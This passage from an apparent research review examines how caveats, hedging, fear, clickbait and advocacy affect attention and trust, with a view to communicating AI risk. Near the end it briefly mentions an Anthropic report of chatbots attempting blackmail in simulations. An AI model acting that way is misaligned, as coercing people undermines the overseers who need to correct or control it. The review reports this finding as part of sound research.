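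Bott and colleagues then put 29 journalism students in a mock newsroom and gave them 40 minutes to decide which press releases deserved a story. Neither caveats nor softer headlines had a detectable effect on their choices. For releases with caveats, the students gave 17 reasons that mentioned the caveat or the need for more research, and 306 unrelated reasons. All 17 were reasons for rejecting a release, however, so caveats do sometimes count against a release. Students may also be more tolerant of caveats than working journalists are. The article mentions a study by Schat and colleagues in which press releases with caveats got slightly less coverage.

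The larger weakness is that the online participants were paid to read each story through and couldn't scroll past it, and in the main experiment the caveat came at the end. These results are good evidence that a caveat doesn't spoil a story for someone who is already reading it, but they provide little evidence about the effect of a caveat in a headline or in the first ten seconds of a video.

### Hedged posts on social media

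The best evidence that cautious wording reduces reach comes from Twitter. In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) analysed 2.16 million tweets about research findings from about 888,000 accounts. They used a language model, which other researchers had trained on human ratings, to score how uncertain each tweet sounded.

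When a person posted a tweet one standard deviation more uncertain than their usual, it got about 4% fewer retweets. People who were habitually one standard deviation more uncertain than others got about 10% fewer. The 4% figure is the better guide to the effect of wording because it compares tweets by the same person, rather than by different people with different followers. It is still only a correlation. A tweet may sound uncertain because the finding is weak, and weak findings may be less interesting to share.

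To test the effect of wording alone, researchers asked ChatGPT to write two versions of ten tweets, one that sounded certain and one that sounded uncertain, and showed 292 people one version of each tweet. People were slightly less willing to share the uncertain versions, by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

The two versions were extreme, though. One original tweet reported that a probiotic "may increase" the absorption of amino acids. The certain version was an overclaim, in which a study "unequivocally demonstrates" that the probiotic "significantly enhances" absorption. The uncertain version hedged three times, with a study that "suggests" it "might potentially" do so. A plain "may" would presumably lose less attention, and communicators who hedge once where it matters have no reason to hedge the same claim again.

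### Emotional headlines and clickbait

Clickbait means headlines written mainly to get a click, often by teasing readers or overselling the content. The American site Upworthy, founded in 2012, was one of its most successful pioneers. Editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the site tested the most promising ones by showing them to visitors at random. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) made the results available to researchers in *The Upworthy Research Archive, a time series of 32,487 experiments*.

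In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues used 12,448 of these tests, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. They counted negative words such as "wrong", "bad" and "awful", and compared headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

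These percentages are relative to a low click rate. On average, 1.39% of people who saw a headline clicked on it, so if 100,000 people saw one, an additional negative word would add about 32 clicks to the usual 1,390. Other differences between headlines mattered far more. In one test of a story about cannabis, a teasing headline about the numbers 4 and 20 had a click rate of 0.94%, which was 62% higher than the 0.58% for a headline that promised to explain why a question is "kind of important".

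The results for particular emotions don't support trying to frighten people into paying attention. Sad words raised clicks slightly, but words associated with fear lowered them by 0.7% for each standard deviation, and the result for anger was inconclusive. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that fear would attract clicks, partly because earlier studies had linked fear and anger to sharing. To explain the difference, they suggest that people click in private but share in public, where they think about how they will look. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* also links negativity to sharing. A frightening title could therefore lose some clicks but still be shared more by the people who do click.

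Upworthy's methods also seem to have become less effective over time. The model's estimate was that headlines published one standard deviation later had about 27% lower odds of a click, a much larger difference than any emotional word made. Robertson and colleagues think readers responded best while the style was new. The site's audience and the platforms that sent it traffic were also changing, so the decline may not mean that audiences tire of clickbait, but a creator who plans to publish for years should take that possibility seriously.

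The data have two problems. Upworthy randomised whole headlines rather than single words, so a headline with more negative words usually differed in other ways too. The randomisation also failed for a while. Matias and colleagues later published a correction saying that 7,004 tests (22% of the total), all from between June 2013 and January 2014, may be faulty. The Upworthy Research Archive (2024) attributes this to a likely fault in a cache, a store of ready-made pages that probably served everyone the same headline until it expired, so that visitors at different times of day saw different headlines. Robertson and colleagues' data cover those months. The fault probably made their results noisier without favouring negative words, but the study's exact percentages need some caution.

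These findings don't measure accuracy, which is separate from tone. "Many researchers think AI could kill everyone" is very negative and true, while "AI will definitely cure cancer by 2028" is cheerful and unsupported. Upworthy's data don't record which headlines were misleading. The data also can't explain the success of the retitled "murder" video, since "blackmail" was already a negative word.

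### True and false stories on Twitter

People usually cite *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) for the claim that lies travel faster than the truth. It covers about 126,000 retweet chains from 2006 to 2017, in which about three million people shared claims that six fact-checking organisations had judged true, false or mixed.

False claims were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, even after adjusting for how active the posting accounts were and how many followers they had. True claims took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts didn't cause the difference, because they spread true and false claims about equally.

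Vosoughi and colleagues think novelty is part of the explanation. They compared the rumours with tweets that about 5,000 users had seen in the previous 60 days, and found that the false rumours were less like those tweets than the true ones were. People also replied to false rumours with more surprise and disgust. But the researchers say they can't show that novelty caused the retweets.

However, an earlier study by Friggeri and colleagues of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook found that true rumours got more shares each than false ones. Vosoughi and colleagues mention this study but consider it less conclusive because it was smaller and ended before false news became so common.

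According to *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion (2022)*, Juul and colleagues found in 2021 that true and false news spread by much the same mechanism and differ mainly in how infectious they are. This helps explain how false news could gain such a large lead. Suppose each person who sees a claim passes it on to 0.8 new people on average. One initial reader then leads to 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …, or five readers in all. If the average is 0.9 instead, the total is ten, so a small increase in people's willingness to share doubles the audience.

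The 70% difference doesn't measure how much exaggerating a message helps it spread, because nobody took one true story, wrote a false version of it and compared the two. The false rumours and the true ones were different stories, and the false ones had the advantage that their inventors could make up anything. Fact-checkers also choose claims that somebody doubts, so the true stories weren't a sample of ordinary accurate news. Three students checked 13,240 rumour chains that the fact-checking organisations hadn't covered, and the results were nearly identical, which partly answers this objection.

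### Journalists, readers and algorithms

These studies disagree partly because they differ in who chooses what gets attention. Journalists read the press release, may look at the paper, and have to defend the story to an editor. They can recognise hype and see an interesting finding behind a cautious sentence. They also have preferences. *Manufacturing Pessimism* describes decades of research in which negative, large and unexpected events get the most prominent coverage, though an event can be all three without being exaggerated.

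Fiscutean and Rosu found that both science publications and general-interest media used more language about scientific uncertainty when the COVID-19 pandemic began, but only the science publications kept this up until the pandemic was declared over. Caution seems easier to sustain with an audience that came for science. Reporters sometimes made findings sound *less* certain than the scientists had, according to a computer analysis of hundreds of thousands of articles and papers described by Poynter, which covers the news industry.

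Readers who scroll past a headline see it for a second or two and have nothing else to judge by, so its wording influences them more. When they share something, they also have to consider what their friends will think of it.

A ranking algorithm estimates what people will do, usually from what earlier viewers did, and shows them more of whatever is likely to produce the behaviour its owner wants. It can do this without assessing whether a claim is true. *Manufacturing Pessimism* argues that such systems reproduce the newsroom's preference for negative stories and often intensify it. The owner can also change the algorithm, as Facebook did in response to Upworthy, so a style that does well one year may be penalised the next.

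Whether a video platform favors exact or misleading titles depends heavily on how its algorithm ranks videos. Suppose a platform shows two titles for the same video to 100,000 people each. The exact title gets 5,000 clicks and people watch for an average of six minutes, which makes 30,000 viewer-minutes. The misleading title gets 8,000 clicks, but viewers don't find what they expected and leave after an average of three minutes, which makes 24,000. An algorithm that rewards clicks would promote the misleading title, while one that rewards watching time would promote the exact one. If viewers who clicked the misleading title stayed longer than three minutes and 45 seconds on average, it would lead on watching time too.

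### What carries over to AI videos

None of these experiments and media analyses used video, and none measured how long people kept watching. The finding most likely to apply to video is that the subject affects attention more than the caveats do. Extinction is more gripping than vitamin D, and a creator who explains the uncertainty halfway through a good video probably loses few viewers. Creators also have little reason to expect a more negative title to attract much more attention.

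Caveats about AI risk may be harder to place. In a typical health story, the headline states a finding, the caveat qualifies it later, and the reader learns both. With AI risk, the uncertainty is a large part of the news, so it has to be in the main claim, as in "AI could kill everyone, and experts disagree enormously about how likely that is." The studies of press releases suggest that journalists will accept this, while the Twitter experiment suggests that it may reduce sharing somewhat.

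Exact wording is most likely to cost attention in titles and thumbnails. A title has room for very few words, and a viewer may never see anything else. The most useful test would randomly assign viewers to see the same AI video with either an exact title or a misleading one, then count the minutes watched. It would also need to ask viewers afterwards what they thought the video had claimed, and check months later how many had come back for another.

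## Experiments on trust: hedging, fear and open advocacy

The toy model also assumed that an exaggeration makes each of the speaker's later messages worth 30% less to the audience. Hardly anyone has measured that loss. Researchers have instead tested what happens to trust when speakers admit uncertainty, frighten people or back a policy. Almost all of these experiments concern health, climate or official statistics, and in most, participants read a single message and answered questions immediately afterwards.

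### Ranges and vague hedges

Scientists and journalists often leave out uncertainty because they expect it to make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in five experiments with almost 5,800 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text that estimated UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a vague statement that the figure was uncertain and could be "somewhat higher or lower".

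Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.52 without a hedge, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague statement. Trust in the report's writers fell from 4.55 to 4.19 with the vague statement but didn't fall with the range.

Pooling the four online experiments gave a similar result. The vague statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. The range lowered them by 0.15 and 0.03, and the second drop could easily be due to chance. A drop of 0.55 means that about 71% of the people who saw no hedge trusted the number more than the average reader of the vague statement did. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that trusting an uncertain number less is reasonable. Trust in the source is therefore the better measure of how much a hedge damages the speaker's credibility.

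Giving a range instead of a central estimate lowered trust in the number, but giving both had no detectable effect. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't lower trust, but it also didn't make readers think the number was less certain, so it failed as a hedge. Doubling or halving the width of the range made little difference, perhaps because readers didn't know how wide a range to expect.

The last experiment took place on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a story on unemployment. Those who saw the rate as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. The result is more convincing because these people were reading a real news story, but the range was narrow and most readers trusted the statisticians anyway.

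In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Giving a range lowered trust in the number slightly, if at all, and had no effect on trust in the source. Saying that uncertainty existed, without saying how much, could lower trust in both.

Averages can hide opposite reactions, though. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older studies of environmental health risks in which giving a range made officials seem honest and competent to between 25% and 49% of people, but dishonest and incompetent to between 8% and 20%.

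The most recent synthesis, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), found no overall effect of communicating uncertainty on trust in the source across 28 studies, 23 of which found no effect individually. But most of the studies used invented situations without a real communicator, whereas someone who has watched Hank Green for years can judge him by much more than one hedge.

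### When experts disagree

A speaker may also have to admit that experts contradict each other. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, covered 68 experiments with 38,947 participants and sorted the messages by the kind of uncertainty in them:

- Technical uncertainty is a range, a margin of error or a probability.
- Deficient uncertainty is a known gap in knowledge, such as a lack of research.
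- Scientific uncertainty is the possibility that later work will overturn any finding.
- Consensus uncertainty is disagreement among experts or between studies.

Consensus uncertainty accounted for most of the harmful effects and never had a beneficial one. By the reviewers' count, technical uncertainty had only positive effects or none. That count is a little generous, because their own table includes a 1995 experiment by Johnson and Slovic in which giving a range made people trust the source more but think it less expert. The reviewers also counted significant results instead of averaging effect sizes, so they could have missed small negative effects.

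Much of the harm in these studies consisted of people learning that scientists were uncertain. Of the 17 publications in which disagreement had a negative effect, ten found that audiences thought scientists were less certain, and only four found that credibility fell. It is a failure for a vaccine campaign if viewers wrongly conclude that scientists are divided. But experts on AI risk do disagree widely, so viewers who conclude that they are divided are right, and the findings are less bad for people who talk about AI risk than they first appear.

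Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, averaged the effects of uncertainty across 43 articles. Disagreement made attitudes 0.12 standard deviations less favourable to the message but didn't detectably change credibility. Admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations. These effects are tiny. Uncertainty of any kind slightly lowered credibility for health topics but not for technology, which is mildly encouraging for communication about AI.

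Reactions to hedging may also depend on what people already believe. In van der Bles and colleagues' experiment on migration statistics, people's views on immigration affected how much they trusted the number but not how they reacted to the hedge. But in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected people to lose trust when somebody hedges evidence they already agree with, and concluded that prior beliefs do matter. If so, a hedge about AI risk could put off worried viewers and win over sceptical ones.

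Strydhorst and Landrum (2026), in *Too sure or not sure enough*, suggest that knowledgeable people trust scientists whose level of uncertainty matches their own tolerance for it, so the same script may sound overconfident to one expert group and evasive to another.

### One AI estimate in three wordings

The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. The table shows what the pooled results of van der Bles and colleagues predict, in standard deviations, for three ways of reporting the survey.

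| Wording | Predicted change in trust in the number | Predicted change in trust in the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Point: "The median researcher puts the chance at 5%." | Baseline | Baseline |
| Range: "The median researcher puts the chance at 5%, and nine in ten answers fall between 0% and 70%." | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Vague phrase: "The median researcher puts the chance at 5%, but there is some uncertainty and it could be higher or lower." | −0.55 | −0.21 |

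The range is the best choice on these figures. It loses the speaker almost no trust, while the vague phrase loses more and tells the audience less. The point estimate keeps the most trust but doesn't show listeners how much researchers disagree.

Quoting the range from 0% to 70% may well reduce trust more than van der Bles and colleagues found. They tested facts about the past and present, which somebody could in principle check, whereas extinction is a forecast, and people generally dislike uncertainty when they make decisions about the future. The range also reflects disagreement among experts rather than imprecise measurement, so the experiments on disagreement, in which people became less inclined to accept the claim, may predict its effect better. Few of the ranges in any of these experiments were wide enough to include both no danger and probable catastrophe.

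Earthquakes are a closer comparison because experts have to warn about rare disasters they can't predict well. Gustafson and Rice mention an experiment by Nakayachi and colleagues with 750 people, who trusted scientists more when a risk estimate came with an explanation of its limits.

In *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, people who learned that evidence was of uncertain quality trusted and used it about as little as if it had been of low quality. Giving a reason for the uncertainty didn't help. Geoffrey Hinton has made a similar admission about AI, saying that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Audiences may trust a risk estimate less when a speaker follows his example, but the speaker should probably accept that because the lower trust is justified.

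Where possible, explaining what the spread depends on helps listeners. The Forecasting Research Institute estimates 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These estimates are for a different question from the one in the table, but listeners can see why the two numbers differ, which they can't with "somewhere between 0% and 70%".

### Frightening messages

A fear appeal describes a threat to make people act. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples with about 27,000 people and found that fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by about 0.29 standard deviations on average. The appeals worked better when they described what people could do, and when the goal was a single act instead of a lasting habit. The team found no conditions in which fear backfired.

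The usual explanation is the extended parallel process model, which *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* calls one of the most widely applied theories of fear appeals. In this model, people first judge how serious a threat is and whether it could affect them. If it worries them, they consider whether they can do anything about it. If they think they can, they try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Otherwise, they try to control their fear, perhaps by deciding that the speaker is exaggerating.

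Fear could damage credibility when it makes audiences defensive. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach found in 1953 that anxious audiences may stop paying attention, avoid the subject or turn against the communicator. Tannenbaum and colleagues measured persuasion, so the average effect they report doesn't show how often an audience does what the speaker wants but trusts the speaker less.

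Not everyone accepts the favourable verdict. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute in which critics say that fear makes people defensive and works only in rare cases. In a study by Nyhan and colleagues, discussed in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, pictures of sick children even strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

Attitudes are also easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and reports generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one measured behaviour. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal, and just as many people got vaccinated either way.

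Climate change, like AI risk, is a danger that no individual can remove, and researchers have tested messages about it. In 2011 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave students a news article about global warming that ended with either devastation or possible solutions. The bleak ending made students who strongly believed the world is fair more sceptical about global warming. That experiment was small, so I put more weight on a much larger one from 2024, in which Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries.

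Of the approaches tested, a gloomy message increased people's willingness to share climate information the most, by about 12%. But none increased people's effort on a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several reduced it.

This partly supports the people who want to shock first, because fear may well help a message spread. Getting people to act is harder, because a message to a legislator, unlike a vaccine that protects whoever takes it, helps only if many other people send one and the government responds effectively. A frightening AI video should therefore ask for one specific act and explain how it could help, which is close to John Sherman's advice to persuade people that they can make a difference.

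### Scientists who take sides

Many scientists fear that they will lose their reputation for objectivity if they back a policy. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2017. According to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, 1,235 Americans read a short biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson, described as either a climate scientist or the chief meteorologist at a local television station. Each then read one of six Facebook posts by him, chosen at random.

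The mildest post reported that atmospheric carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million. Others discussed the pros and cons of several policies, called for action in general, or backed a specific measure. Wilson's credibility did not fall even when he called for limits on emissions from coal power plants. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes that fall as slight. People seem to have objected to nuclear power more than to the advocacy itself.

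One of the researchers described the study's limits in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article in The Conversation. The posts only promoted an interview, which participants never saw, and none was openly partisan. Participants rated every post as more scientific than political. Conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything.

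Beall, Myers and colleagues, in *Controversy matters*, extended the test to flu, marijuana and severe weather as well as climate change. Again, the scientist lost credibility only when backing a very specific or highly controversial policy.

*Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* cites a less reassuring experiment by Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland, in which people trusted climate scientists less after reading that individuals or governments needed to change what they do. The messages may explain the difference from Kotcher's result, since "you must change" is more demanding than "the government should limit coal".

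Taking sides in party politics is riskier still. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president in 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports that reminding people of the endorsement lowered trust in the journal among supporters of Donald Trump. Any gain among Biden's supporters was too small to offset the loss.

Advocacy may also achieve little. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) told 2,856 Americans about a protest over oil and gas drilling. Support for drilling was no lower when an environmental scientist had endorsed or joined the protest.

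These findings suggest that AI researchers can call for government action with little risk to their credibility, but that tying the cause to a party or an unpopular measure is dangerous. A pause in advanced AI had majority support in the Data for Progress poll, so calling for one may affect credibility more like Wilson's post about coal than his post about nuclear power. That could change if opponents make a pause a partisan issue.

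*Advocacy*, which draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, points out that scientists also worry about losing the respect of their colleagues, and a survey of the public can't measure that. Researchers know less about scientists who share their personal feelings, according to *Narratives of hope and concern*. This gap is important for AI because people such as Jacob Coxon attract attention partly by saying how worried they are.

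### Easy explanations

A clear explanation can make people overestimate how well they understand a subject. Lisa Scharrer and colleagues call this the easiness effect. In their 2017 study, people without specialist training read real science articles written either for the public or for experts. After reading the articles for the public, they agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their own judgement of them, though they were no better able to check whether the claims were right.

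This helps communicators somewhat, because an easy text is more persuasive. But the effect works for any claim. A simple video explaining why AI will kill everyone, or why chatbots are harmless, could leave viewers confident that they can settle a question on which specialists disagree. Whichever video they see first may then make them less interested in what experts think.

A creator can explain the basic argument in plain words rather than jargon and then show where it gets difficult, for instance by having two researchers who accept the same facts explain why one estimates the risk at 1% and the other at 50%. Scharrer's readers judged written articles after a single reading, so the effect may not be as strong for video or last for months.

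### Warnings that don't come true

The risk of "crying wolf" is that people ignore later warnings after earlier ones prove false. *What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges* discusses this risk using the example of an influential paper from about twenty years earlier on how climate change would affect wildlife. Media hype about that earlier paper drew attention to a neglected threat, but it may also have put the credibility of later warnings at risk. The source is a commentary and did not measure whether credibility suffered.

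Weather warnings provide better data, because they are frequent and people soon find out whether they were right. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes in places with different records of false alarms. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed an estimated 12% to 29% more people, probably because residents had stopped taking warnings seriously, though the places may have differed in other ways.

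In a 2015 experiment, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested whether false alarms reduce trust in advice. Participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computerised aid. They trusted and followed the advice less when it gave more false alarms, but slightly reducing the false alarms didn't help. Showing participants the probability of freezing did help, and also improved their decisions. This is one of the few experiments in which people could learn from a source's record, although it was a simulation and the source was a machine.

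*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment by Batteux and colleagues in which people read a government representative's message about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, in either a confident or an uncertain version. The uncertainty didn't necessarily reduce trust at first. When people then learned that the vaccines worked less well than the message had said, trust generally fell, but it fell less among those who had read the uncertain version.

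Even this covers only two messages. Gustafson and Rice left out experiments that presented several messages in sequence. In the one long-term experiment they mention, Retzbach and Maier gave 945 people mixed evidence about nanotechnology and found no change in their beliefs or trust. None of these researchers followed a well-known speaker for years, as a study of AI communicators would need to.

Hedging should protect a speaker whose warning doesn't come true. Suppose a listener sees a 50% chance that the speaker's estimate is right and a 50% chance that there is no risk. The speaker gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years, and ten years pass safely. That outcome had a 90% chance if the estimate was right and a 100% chance if there was no risk, so the listener should now give the estimate a 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or 47%, chance of being right, barely below the original 50%. If the speaker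 had said 99%, that chance would fall to 0.01 / (0.01 + 1), or about 1%.

Real listeners may be less forgiving, especially if they remember "10%" as "AI will kill us by 2036". Giving a date makes this more likely, because the public can see when it passes. The scenario *AI 2027*, for example, included forecasts that its forecasters later revised in some cases. A speaker who gives a date should say at the same time how likely it is that nothing will have happened by then.

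## Randomised experiments with messages about AI risk

Researchers have also run a few experiments on warnings about AI itself. The largest tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about the harms AI already causes. Another tested whether describing AI as though it thinks and makes decisions affects readers, and gave some of them an openly alarming set of articles. Both assigned people to messages at random, unlike the before-and-after survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

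### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

According to the distraction hypothesis, warnings about extinction draw attention away from problems such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. *Nature* made this complaint in its 2023 editorial, and some critics add that the distraction benefits AI companies.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They ran three studies in 2024, with different participants in each: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

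One group read five headlines about existential risks, each with the opening lines of a story. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that tone and political slant would be the same across topics.

All participants then rated statements about what AI might do. In Study 1, AI's "capability" was measured by how likely participants thought AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, which mixes what AI could do with what it would do. Participants in later studies therefore also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the answers.

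| Belief | Study and scale | Effect | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing existential harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI is capable of causing immediate harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
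| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 2 (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would have a significant impact | 2 (1 to 10) | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, recording them publicly before collecting the data. If all 69 effects were zero, about three p-values would still fall below 0.05 by chance. The adjusted p-values are higher to allow for this. Seven of the ten results in the table are below 0.05 before the adjustment, and only three remain below it afterwards.

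Two of those three are the rises in AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm, so the headlines very probably had that effect. The effect was small, though. A rise of 0.28 is 7% of the distance from 1 to 5, and on the ten-point scale the result was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment. Someone could also believe that AI is capable of causing a catastrophe and still think one very unlikely.

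The only evidence for distraction comes from Study 2, where people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That result narrowly missed the significance threshold after adjustment. Study 3, which was larger, found a slight rise instead, which weakens the critics' case. Study 1 also goes against the critics, because its existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, and this was the third result to survive the adjustment.

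Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence that messages about long-term AI risks distract people from present ones, which seems right. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. A communicator who opens with extinction is therefore unlikely to make viewers care less about AI's effect on their jobs.

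The design makes distraction somewhat hard to find, because people rated each risk separately and could give high marks to all of them. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings, which force a choice, but their main results come from the ratings. The distraction hypothesis is also partly about institutions. A person can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. No survey of individuals can show whether extinction crowds out other subjects in newspapers or legislatures.

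Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read. This fits *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a message test in which existential risk did worst. More surprisingly, participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. Perhaps they found it hard to take the catastrophic scenarios literally, or rated immediate harms so highly that the scale left little room to rate existential harms higher.

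### Human-like wording and a "Doomsday" packet

Writers often say that an AI system "thinks", "wants" or "decides". Critics say this anthropomorphic (human-like) language makes people overestimate what the systems can do. Communicators on AI risk have a particular reason to care, because it is hard to describe a chatbot attempting blackmail without such verbs.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans without a computing background seven or eight pages of articles to read. Some packets covered large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and others covered systems that recommend films and products. Each came in two versions, one saying that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth packet, called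 Doomsday, contained unedited excerpts about catastrophic risks. Participants answered questions before and after reading. The researchers analysed 815 of the 900 responses, and most of those excluded came from people who had done badly on a reading quiz.

The team judged the results by Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The hypotheses were that the wording had no effect, and that it had an effect in either direction, probably no larger than about half a point on a five-point scale. Unlike an ordinary p-value, a Bayes factor can provide evidence for no effect as well as against it. Hou and colleagues treat a factor below 3 as inconclusive, above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong.

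For the belief that humans may lose control of AI, the Bayes factor was 7.14 in favour of no effect when the two technologies were combined. If the two hypotheses were considered equally likely beforehand, "no effect" now has a probability of 7.14 / (7.14 + 1), or 88%. Twelve of the 13 outcomes favoured no effect, with factors between 3.8 and 9.2, and the other was inconclusive.

That is decent evidence against a large immediate effect, but it is weaker for language models, the technology that matters most here. Among people who read about them, the evidence favoured no effect on only seven of the 13 outcomes, and loss of control was not one of the seven. The conclusion also depends on the expected effect size. When the researchers halved it, the number of language-model outcomes above the threshold of 3 fell from seven to two. None of the language-model outcomes showed good evidence of an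 effect either, so the data can't distinguish a small effect from none.

After the quiz, 175 of the 200 people who read the human-like language-model packet remained, compared with 162 of the 200 who read the other version. Human-like wording may be easier to follow, but the gap could also be chance, especially as the quiz excluded almost the same number of readers from each of the two recommendation packets.

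The 97 people who read the Doomsday packet came to see AI's effect on society less favourably. The packet combined a white paper on catastrophic AI risks, a New York Times story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on blackmail by chatbots in simulations, apparently the same research behind Drew Spartz's "murder" video. The readers' average answer moved by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, or a tenth of its length. The Bayes factor in favour of a change was 147,324, so the change was almost certainly real, but the Bayes factor does not measure its size.

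Hou and colleagues compared Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. Since chance decided who read which packet, the other four groups provide a useful comparison:

| Average change after reading (five-point scales) | Doomsday packet | Other four packets |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Safety testing works | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

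In the last row, agreement about losing control fell in every group, even among people who had read about catastrophe, probably because the questions changed. People were first asked whether AI can influence opinions, which is easy to accept, and after reading they were asked whether humans might become unable to turn AI off. Agreement fell least among Doomsday readers, so that packet may well have made them more worried than they would otherwise have been. However, the gap between them and readers of the human-like language-model packet was only 0.15 points, and the researchers did not test it.

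Hou and colleagues also report strong evidence that Doomsday readers described AI in more human-like terms in their writing, but the factor they give, 2.67, is inconclusive by their own standard.

They suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style, and the results give some support to this. But the Doomsday packet differed from the others in its facts, sources and tone, and any of these could explain the results. The results also don't show that exaggeration works, because nobody read a measured version of the Doomsday articles.

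As in the online experiments on caveats, the conditions encouraged unusually careful reading. Participants earned $16.50, spent an average of 38 minutes on the whole task, and took a quiz after each article.

### Caveats, probabilities and messengers

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* is an informal study, but it is the closest test of how people respond to a warning that includes opposing arguments. It polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, asking how likely very advanced AI is to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment before and after showing them one of eleven short arguments.

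In the first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Afterwards 21 people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 didn't change it. In the main round, without counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3%. Listing counterarguments may therefore be enough to make a warning reassure people. That would be much worse for careful communicators than any result in the experiments on hedging. But the first round had only 40 people, and the two rounds ran one after the other, without random assignment between them. A list of counterarguments also challenges a message much more than a caveat does. One reader suggested answering each counterargument, as a careful video normally would.

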